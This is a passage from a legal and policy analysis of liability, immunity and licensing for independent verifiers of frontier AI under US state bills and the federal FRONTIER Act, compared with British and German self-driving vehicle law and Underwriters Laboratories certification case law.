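Both bills require the state to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, however careful the IVO was. An IVO that verifies more systems is therefore more likely to lose its licence, even if its work is just as good. If each verified system had a 1% chance of causing such harm in a year, independently of the others, an IVO with 10 systems would have about a 10% chance of facing revocation that year, and one with 200 would have about an 87% chance.

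The state can give an IVO a chance to fix the problem before revoking its licence, and would probably do so often. Under both bills, a developer is protected only if a licensed IVO had verified its system, so revoking a large IVO's licence could expose hundreds of developers to lawsuits at once. Officials would be reluctant to do that, much as governments hesitate to ruin one of the four big accounting firms.

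Connecticut has a more modest pilot. Under SB 5, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five outside verifiers to check compliance with laws on AI and data privacy, and the results will be evaluated separately (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) reports that SB 5 became law on 27 May 2026, although Fathom credits the pilot to another bill, HB 5222. An earlier draft of SB 5 also contained a safe harbour that gave companies some protection under the state's privacy and unfair trade laws if they followed approved guidelines.

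The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced, would have required IVOs to get a licence and revoked it after material harm, but it offered developers no protection from lawsuits. The version that passed instead has a legislative commission study whether such a licensing scheme is feasible. The commission's recommendations were due on 1 November 2026, according to BillTrack50.

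## The FRONTIER Act and outside evaluators of AI companies

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). State legislatures were then debating whether to license IVOs. Under the federal bill, almost nobody could sue an IVO after a catastrophe, whereas California left the courts to decide whether victims can sue one.

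The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two representatives released in June. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

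The July bill would override less state law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits, among the laws this provision targets. California's SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

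### The developers and models it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model. Trahan's summary defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. These companies must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of learning of them.

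A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must write a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an IVO, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

The auditor can mostly check facts, but the IVO has to predict a model's benefits and risks, because the bill treats safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore pass with a larger risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon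 such as a biological or cyber weapon, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The computing threshold may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Under the July text, those models would not be frontier models, however dangerous, unless the bill's counting method raised their totals.

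Anthropic would still need an IVO if it had trained even one model above the threshold and met the financial tests. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the IVO would not have to assess its smaller models. The government also could not use the bill's emergency powers against those models, unless they were derived from one already under an order. Officials could not fix this by regulation because they could raise the threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

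### What an IVO would do

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, how it would keep them up to date and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

The developer "retains" the IVO, which presumably means the developer chooses and pays it. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and doesn't require random assignment, which was part of the successful reform in Gujarat. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check whether an IVO's results hold up, somewhat like Gujarat's repeat checks.

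IVOs would get much better access than TÜV Rheinland's auditors had at PIP. When an IVO asks, the developer must promptly provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer can impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must describe any important limits on its access in its report.

The IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad one. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it. If the IVO later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

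A senior person at the IVO signs each report, certifying that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important, that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The signature does not guarantee that the model is safe.

A developer can apparently ignore the IVO's recommendations without breaking the bill's verification rules, as long as it is honest about doing so. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap. The bill itself relies on disclosure and, for the worst cases, emergency orders.

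The first compulsory report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law, even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the day the licensing rules were ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those rules. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, developers would have a year to hire an IVO, and the first report could take another six months.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring up to ten years in prison.

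An "imminent" risk may be easier to show under the FRONTIER Act than under the draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, officials would need to show that the risk exists now, but not that an attack is about to happen. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, so *Varig* would probably stop victims from suing the government if the Secretary read an IVO's warning and did nothing.

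### The immunity in section 5(q)

Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune "from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed becomes reality. The IVO must have held a licence when it did the assessment, but it stays immune for that work even if it later loses the licence because the work was very poor.

The immunity covers "all claims for loss", whoever brings them. It would bar claims by victims and their insurers, and probably by a developer that had paid for a careless assessment and wanted its money back after a disaster.

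The immunity doesn't cover smaller accidents. Oddly, an IVO could face an ordinary negligence claim if its carelessness contributed to ten deaths, but would probably be immune if the same carelessness contributed to 60. The definition of catastrophic risk requires the risk to be foreseeable, so an IVO claiming immunity would have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, which is usually the victims' argument.

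The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that shields companies supplying vaccines and other treatments in public health emergencies. Willful misconduct is harder to prove than recklessness, because the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

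Congress paired the PREP Act's shield with a compensation fund for people whom the treatments seriously injure. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund.

Victims must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, the same demanding standard as in Ohio's bill. They lose automatically if the IVO followed the Act and all the Under Secretary's rules and guidance. They also can't demand the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. Those documents would contain most of the evidence of what the IVO knew and intended. In France, the PIP scandal led to a criminal investigation in time to help victims, but an AI disaster might not.

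The exception also does not cover property damage. A company whose factory was destroyed could not recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied in its report.

The bill protects "an IVO" but doesn't mention its employees, so victims might try to sue the person who signed the report. It is also unclear whether subcontractors are protected. The bill makes them "stand in the place of" the IVO that hired them, but it grants immunity only to an IVO with a licence.

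### Losing the licence

An IVO's main risk is that the Under Secretary will revoke its licence. The rules must require revocation if, for example, the IVO loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, or uses obsolete methods. They must also require it if models the IVO verified lacked acceptable safeguards, so even a careful IVO could lose its licence, as under Ohio's bill.

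The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence without waiting for a disaster, as soon as evidence showed that a verified model's risks outweighed its benefits. An IVO could also keep its licence after a disaster by arguing that the risk had been worth taking. If a model had a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe and was expected to save many lives, the catastrophe alone would not prove that the IVO had been wrong to verify it.

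An IVO can also keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem in a report, that it recommended fixes that would have been adequate, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make those fixes and not because of any fault in the IVO's own work.

This exception encourages IVOs to warn, since a warning may later save their business. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, much as rating agencies became more cautious when they feared lawsuits. Developers would press them to list fewer, and could hire a less demanding IVO.

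Developers can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's verification rules, but the bill sets no fine for an IVO that does its job badly. An IVO that knowingly lied in its reports would probably still be committing the ordinary federal crime of lying to the government. The strength of the system therefore depends heavily on whether the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licences. That would be harder if there were only two or three IVOs. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on their number and independence.

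### One attack under the bill

In March, an IVO reports that a very large developer's frontier model has acceptable safeguards against helping people make chemical weapons. In July, attackers use the model to get instructions that are not publicly available, and they release a nerve agent in a railway station. The attack kills 80 people and contaminates nearby shops. The risk was foreseeable, so the attack counts as a catastrophe under the bill.

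| What the IVO had done | Families' claim against the IVO | Shop owners' claim against the IVO | The IVO's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested carefully but missed the danger** | Barred | Barred | Lost if the safeguards were unacceptable |
| **Skipped important tests promised in its plan** | Barred | Barred | Lost |
| **Warned of the danger and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored** | Barred | Barred | Kept, if its own work was sound |
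| **Hid failed tests to keep its client** | Allowed, but only if they can prove wilful misconduct | Barred | Lost |

(In the third row, March's report would have identified the weakness instead of approving the safeguards.)

Even in the last case, the families might lose. They might be able to show that the IVO lied, but they would also have to show that it ignored a risk so obvious and so large that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. The person who signed the report could answer that the chance of an attack had seemed remote.

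The families could still sue the developer, because the bill gives it no immunity and preserves general state laws that do not single out AI developers. An IVO's warning would be powerful evidence against a developer that had ignored it. If a jury awarded $10 million for each of 80 deaths, the developer would owe $800 million, which a company with billions in revenue could probably pay. For 8,000 deaths it would owe $80 billion and might go bankrupt. A small IVO could pay almost none of either amount.

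The immunity would therefore affect victims' compensation most if a rich company, such as a large accounting firm, became an IVO. With small evaluators, it would mainly affect how careful they are.

### Who evaluates AI companies now

Nobody holds a federal IVO licence yet, but some organisations already examine AI companies from the inside. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

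In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These evaluators vouch for less than an IVO would. They report their findings on particular questions, and as far as is publicly known, neither company needs their approval to release a model. If someone harmed by a model sued METR, METR's legal position would be closer to that of the research council that studied Bangladesh's wells than to that of the aircraft inspector. An American court might still find that METR owed the injured person a duty of care if it had taken on the developer's safety work.

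The announced terms concern access and publication. It isn't publicly known whether the contracts cap the evaluators' liability or require the developer to cover it, as audit contracts often do. Section 5(q) would help these organisations only if they obtained licences.

Demand for outside evaluation may grow before Congress decides who is liable for it. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

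### Whether evaluators need immunity

The best argument for immunity is that without it, evaluators with little money would refuse the riskiest work, as Brundage and colleagues fear. That fear is understandable, because the work the bill requires concerns disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and a single lawsuit could ruin a non-profit evaluator even if the evaluator eventually won.

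Even a good evaluator could miss something a developer had hidden, because auditing technology is still limited. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet feasible. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company.

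However, a claim for negligence already fails if the evaluator took reasonable care. Section 5(q) also goes much further than the narrow safe harbour that the paper recommends, since an IVO that ignored best practice would still be immune. (The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, organisations that might benefit from such protection, although not every author endorses every recommendation.)

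A liability cap like the one German auditors have would ease the fear of ruin with fewer drawbacks. If an IVO's liability stopped at, say, $20 million, it would still have a reason to run the tests it had promised. It might also be able to buy insurance for that amount, though it would face legal costs even when it had been careful.

METR and the other evaluators accepted close access to two of the most advanced developers without any federal immunity, which is modest evidence that total immunity isn't necessary. But they don't sign the certifications the bill would require, and their contracts may protect them, so their willingness to publish findings doesn't prove they would accept an IVO's role on the same terms.

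Most of the bill's critics have focused on weaknesses other than the immunity, but those weaknesses make the immunity harder to defend. According to the LessWrong post, the new office will be unprepared and have too little power. If so, the office might not punish a careless IVO, and the immunity would still prevent victims from suing it. A well-staffed regulator that inspected IVOs often would be a better substitute for lawsuits, though the recent weakening of audit oversight in the United States shows that such a regulator may not stay strict.

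The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that government should do the checking at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet, and hand the work to approved private firms as they develop. That would avoid rushing small IVOs into a role where mistakes could have serious consequences. It would not necessarily help victims, since the government is also hard to sue.

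The bill has supporters too. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, called it the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification of AI. Trahan, in a statement on Capitol Releases, welcomed the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft.

### The November revisions and rival bills

In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the Senate to require independent audits and to have government, rather than AI companies, set safety standards. The coalition's letter (ARI, 2026) also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

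Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

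It is unclear whether the revised text keeps the immunity for IVOs. Dropping the override of state laws would not by itself let victims sue an IVO, because section 5(q) of the July bill separately bars claims under state law. The revised text would also have to remove or narrow that section.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican, said the bill would also bring in outsiders to check developers' work. States could adopt stronger rules. The announcement doesn't address whether victims could sue those outsiders. The sponsors published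 a discussion draft of the text on 2 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act the strongest AI bills so far, and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

None of them is law. The House sent H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. If it lapses with this Congress in January, its sponsors could change the immunity when they reintroduce it.

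## Licensed operators of self-driving vehicles in Britain and Germany

An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would report on an AI model but wouldn't run it, whereas Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes an approved company responsible for how a self-driving car drives for as long as the car is authorised. A second, licensed company must oversee any journey with nobody on board who could take over. If the car injures someone, its motor insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles puts more of the responsibility on the vehicle's owner and a human supervisor.

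Most of the British Act was not yet in force in December 2026, so its two main roles still exist only on paper.

### Authorising the car

The government approves self-driving cars itself. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car that can travel "safely and legally" while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to intervene. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Secretary of State must apply a published statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

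Each authorisation specifies where and under what conditions it applies, so a car might have approval for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets at night. It also states whether a self-driving feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. While the car drives, this person has to stay awake and sober but doesn't have to watch the road, and generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. This immunity normally ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time.

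### The self-driving entity and the operator

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", most likely its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it must make sure that the car continues to meet the safety test after approval. It may have to pay the government a fee, but it can't choose a more lenient certifier, as PIP could have done.

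If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as running a red light, the regulator can act against the self-driving entity without proving that it was careless. It can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It can also issue a "redress notice", which may order the company to compensate road users for loss, damage or annoyance. Anyone awarded money under the notice can collect it as a debt, without first suing for negligence.

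The UK government hasn't yet set a maximum fine. The Department for Transport's December 2025 *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* considers capping fines at a share of turnover, a fixed sum, or whichever is higher. It asks whether a fixed limit should be under £10 million, between £10 million and £25 million, or over £25 million.

A car that can travel without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Department for Transport expects operators to monitor their vehicles and deal with breakdowns, emergencies and passengers in trouble. Remote staff might provide information to the software, for example by identifying an object it can't classify, but the software would still do the driving. In limited cases a remote driver might take the controls. The operator could hire other firms to do some of this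 work but would remain legally responsible for it.

The regulator can issue the same kinds of notices and fines to an operator, but only if the operator has broken a regulatory requirement or ignored an earlier notice. A car running a red light is therefore enough to expose the self-driving entity to a penalty, but not the operator. If the operator's failure was the sole cause of the offence, the self-driving entity cannot be fined, though the regulator could still suspend the car's authorisation.

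### Lying about safety

The Act's harshest penalties for these companies are for deceiving the regulator. A self-driving entity or operator commits a crime if it gives false safety information, or withholds safety information it has to provide, unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Refusing to answer the regulator's formal demands for information can lead to up to two years in prison.

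British regulations may require a company to name a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits an offence involving that information, the named person is guilty too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers who agreed to the offence or knowingly went along with it are also guilty. Unlike the American prosecutors in the Boeing 737 MAX case, a British prosecutor would start with a named person who had accepted responsibility before anything went wrong.

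It will also be a crime to run a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### Paying the victim

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* does more for victims than these penalties, none of which guarantees compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Passengers can claim too, including someone in the driver's seat. The law caps the insurer's liability for property damage but not for injuries.

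The victim must still prove that the car at least partly caused the accident. That could be difficult if the car drove flawlessly but hit a child who ran out from behind a van. The Act doesn't define "caused", and a court might decide that the car was involved in the accident without causing it.

Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as a careless driver or the car's manufacturer. The insurer's claim is no better than the victim's would have been, so to recover from the manufacturer it must prove negligence or, under product liability law, a defect. The manufacturer can defend itself against a product liability claim by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might matter a great deal for new software.

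Suppose an operator runs a fleet of driverless taxis, and one of them hits a cyclist at night because its software doesn't recognise her bicycle trailer. Her injuries and lost earnings come to £1 million. When dividing the blame, the law treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault. The court decides that the cyclist was 20% to blame because she was riding without lights, so the insurer pays her £800,000.

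The table shows who finally bears the loss, excluding legal costs and damage to the taxi. For simplicity, it treats the self-driving entity as the car's manufacturer too.

| What the insurer finds | Cyclist | Insurer | Self-driving entity | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It can prove that the software was defective** | £200,000 | £0 | £800,000 | £0 |
| **It can't prove that anyone else was liable** | £200,000 | £800,000 | £0 | £0 |
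| **The software was defective, but its maker is bankrupt** | £200,000 | £800,000 | £0 | £0 |
| **The operator knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update that would have prevented the crash** | £200,000 | £0 | £0 | £800,000 |

In the last row, the insurer can recover the full sum only if its policy allows it. If the operator had been careless in another way, such as missing an alarm, the policy would normally cover it, so the insurer would bear the loss and probably raise the operator's premium.

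The cyclist receives £800,000 in every row. PIP's victims had to seek compensation from the certifier because the manufacturer had no money, but here the insurer bears the risk that the manufacturer cannot pay. The government approved the car but pays nothing. The cyclist could try to sue it for a careless approval, but she would have little reason to, and English courts are reluctant to hold regulators liable.

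To recover their money, insurers will need the car's records to establish whether the software was driving, because if it wasn't, the ordinary rules for human drivers apply. The Department for Transport is considering whether to make companies keep crash data for 39 months, which covers the usual three-year limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. The 2024 Act lets the government require companies to share data with insurers but doesn't itself impose that duty.

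Victims of an uninsured self-driving car could go without compensation. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates victims of uninsured drivers, and the government is working with it on a way to cover uninsured self-driving cars.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect in July 2021, lets vehicles drive without anyone on board in approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area.

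Each vehicle must have a human technical supervisor, who can work remotely and doesn't watch the road constantly. If the vehicle can't handle a situation within its rules, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or reject. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the self-driving system, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself safely.

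The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must maintain it and make sure someone supervises it. The manufacturer's duties include protecting the vehicle against hacking. But Germany has no close equivalent of Britain's self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for each traffic violation the software commits, such as running a red light.

Since 1909, German law has made a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes, with few exceptions, even if nobody was careless. Britain needed the 2018 Act because its law had depended on a driver's negligence, and a self-driving car might have no driver. Germany mostly had to extend its existing rules. For self-driving vehicles, it doubled the usual limit on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries, to €10 million per accident. Victims can claim more if they prove negligence.

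The keeper must buy liability insurance that also covers the technical supervisor, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the cyclist's crash had happened in Germany, she could have claimed compensation in a similar way. The German cap wouldn't have affected her, but it could limit compensation if a driverless bus crashed with 40 people on board. The supervisor could be personally liable for ignoring an alarm, but because of the compulsory insurance, the victim's compensation doesn't depend on the supervisor's savings.

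The British arrangement seems better at making the company behind the software improve it, because the regulator can act against that company directly. In Germany, pressure on the manufacturer comes more from product liability claims and from the authorities' power over the vehicle's approval.

### The rules in force in late 2026

Britain's insurance rule, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, has been in force since April 2021. The government decided in June 2025 to bring commercial pilots forward by a year, but Jones Day expects the whole 2024 Act to come into force only from late 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, 2026).

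Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026. They can last up to five years, though the first will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). A taxi-like service in London also needs Transport for London's consent.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes an interim route that companies can use until the rest of the Act applies. A company needs an order exempting its vehicles from rules they can't meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The government must also list the vehicles as self-driving under the 2018 Act, which makes their insurers liable to victims without proof of fault. The operator has to show how it detects problems, carry enough insurance to cover all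 its liabilities, and initially report the most urgent safety incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. Pilots therefore already impose many of the duties that licensed operators are likely to have.

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on 4 September that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British company Wayve had begun carrying paying passengers the day before, but under ordinary private hire rules, with a licensed driver who is legally responsible for the car. A cyclist hit by one of these taxis would probably have to prove negligence, since the 2018 Act covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor.

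In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe, even in Germany, five years after its law took effect. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency, situations an operator is supposed to handle.

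Britain doesn't yet have detailed rules for self-driving entities and operators. The government collected evidence on them until March 2026 but had not formally responded when Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Bourne (2026) reports in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that a consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September. The government can't authorise any car under the 2024 Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a final version of the principles.

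### Could it work for general-purpose AI?

The British model looks workable for cars partly because crashes are easy to identify. A crash happens at a known time and place, and the car's records can show whether the software was driving. If a chatbot gives a thousand people slightly bad medical advice, some of them may become ill without suspecting the chatbot, and those who do suspect it may struggle to prove that they would have acted differently without its advice.

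Losses from a single car are also limited by the number of people it can hit, even though British law doesn't cap damages for injuries. A faulty update could cause crashes across a fleet, which is a newer risk for motor insurers, but the regulator could suspend the authorisation after the first few crashes. By contrast, a general-purpose model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths before anyone knew that its safeguards had failed.

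Britain has required drivers to carry liability insurance since 1930, so insurers can estimate what injuries cost from decades of claims. They know less about how often self-driving vehicles will crash, but fleets should produce that evidence fairly quickly. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, and insurance for AI in general is still developing.

Control varies more. An operator of self-driving cars knows where its vehicles are, and the authorisation limits where they may drive themselves. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has some similar powers, such as monitoring use, blocking customers and withdrawing the model, but it loses almost all of them once people have downloaded a copy. Even when the company runs a general-purpose model on its own servers, there is no equivalent of a permitted road, because customers can use the model for tasks that nobody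 assessed.

The licensed-operator model would suit AI with a single, supervised use much better. A hospital could be the licensed operator of a program that reads chest scans, with a duty to notice if its results get worse and to stop using it. An insurer could pay patients first and then claim from the developer. The hardest part would be deciding which claims to pay. A car that hits a cyclist has plainly gone wrong, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for two years, and a careful doctor might have missed it too.

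## Certificates backed by insurance

British motor insurers will pay for a self-driving car's crashes, but the government alone decides whether to approve the car. In the 1890s, by contrast, American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical goods because they were paying for fires caused by faulty wiring. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, now similarly tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and offers insurance for those that pass. Neither arrangement was designed for a catastrophe, for which the closest precedent is an American law on nuclear accidents.

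### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with backing from local fire insurers, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). A shared laboratory could test each product once for all the insurers, none of which could examine every lamp and switch in the buildings it covered.

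By the 1960s UL was a non-profit organisation sponsored by the National Board of Fire Underwriters, and it had listed more than 375,000 products. According to *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a decision of the federal court in Delaware, UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and published the names of those that passed. A manufacturer could also put UL's label on products it had tested itself and found to meet the standards. UL's inspectors visited the factory to check those tests, and could make the manufacturer correct a fault or remove the labels.

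Manufacturers paid UL's fees, just as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland's. But UL's sponsors lost money when a badly tested product burned down an insured building, which gave UL a reason to be strict that TÜV lacked. UL itself did not pay for the fires. Its testing business has since become a listed company, UL Solutions, which earns its money from clients.

### When a mark creates a duty of care

Allen Hempstead worked at an apartment complex in Virginia. In January 1963 a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded while they were fighting a fire, and Hempstead was hurt. He sued the manufacturer and UL, whose label on the extinguisher included the words "Tested 500 pounds" and "Inspected". UL replied that it had no contract with him and had neither made nor sold the extinguisher.

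The judge found no earlier decision on whether a testing company could be liable to a stranger, so he turned to section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. It covers someone who agrees to do work for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If they do the work carelessly, they can be liable for physical harm in any of three situations:

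- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person;
- the client or the injured person relied on their work.

The judge relied on the first, so Hempstead didn't need to show that he had ever noticed the label. UL's approval had also helped get the extinguisher into the building, because the county's fire code let officials rely on that approval when accepting products. But the judge only refused to dismiss the claim. UL still argued that the design was sound and that the manufacturer had joined the metal badly, and Hempstead would have had to prove otherwise at trial.

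In *Hanberry*, which concerned slippery shoes carrying *Good Housekeeping*'s seal, the California court held that the publisher had to take ordinary care before endorsing the shoes because it had lent them its reputation for its own profit. The court refused to impose strict liability because the seal implied, at most, that someone had examined samples, and a publisher that checked the design carefully should not have to pay for one defective pair.

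A certifier's duty extends only to the dangers it agreed to check. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died with a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which had certified appliances of the kind he repaired. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (2003), a California appeal court ruled for UL because UL had tested for fire, electric shock and sharp edges, but never for the medical risks of asbestos. An AI certifier could similarly limit its liability by certifying only that an agent resists hackers, without checking whether the agent's medical advice is safe.

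Claims against a certifier look strongest when it failed to act on its own findings. The *Dekens* judges describe a case in which a plumbing association had listed a brand of plastic pipe. The association learned that the pipe might be substandard, and tests later proved it, but it left the pipe on its list for another eight months. During that time, a builder installed the pipe in a Sacramento apartment complex. The association eventually removed the pipe because the manufacturer hadn't paid its inspection fees. An appeal court allowed the claim over the resulting damage to proceed.

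UL made a similar mistake with a device for saving energy in fluorescent lights. In 1986 two teams of its engineers tested the device separately, apparently by accident. One team approved it, and a month later the other found that it overheated, but UL left it on the approved list. An Ohio company bought 7,145 of the devices. 965 of them failed, and some scorched ceiling tiles. The manufacturer had apparently filed for bankruptcy. In *US Lighting Service v. Llerrad Corp.* (1992), a federal judge held that UL owed the buyer a duty of care. The buyer could seek the cost of buying, installing and removing the devices, but not its lost profits. The judge thought this case was easier than Hempstead's because a jury would only have to decide whether UL had mishandled its own procedure, without second-guessing a safety standard.

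Not every court agrees. A federal judge in Tennessee rejected a claim against UL in 1974, mainly because the claimant could recover from someone else. In Illinois, a jury cleared UL of negligence over a meat tenderiser. These rulings show that American certifiers can be sued over their marks, but none ordered a certifier to pay, so they offer little evidence of how often certifiers lose.

### AIUC-1

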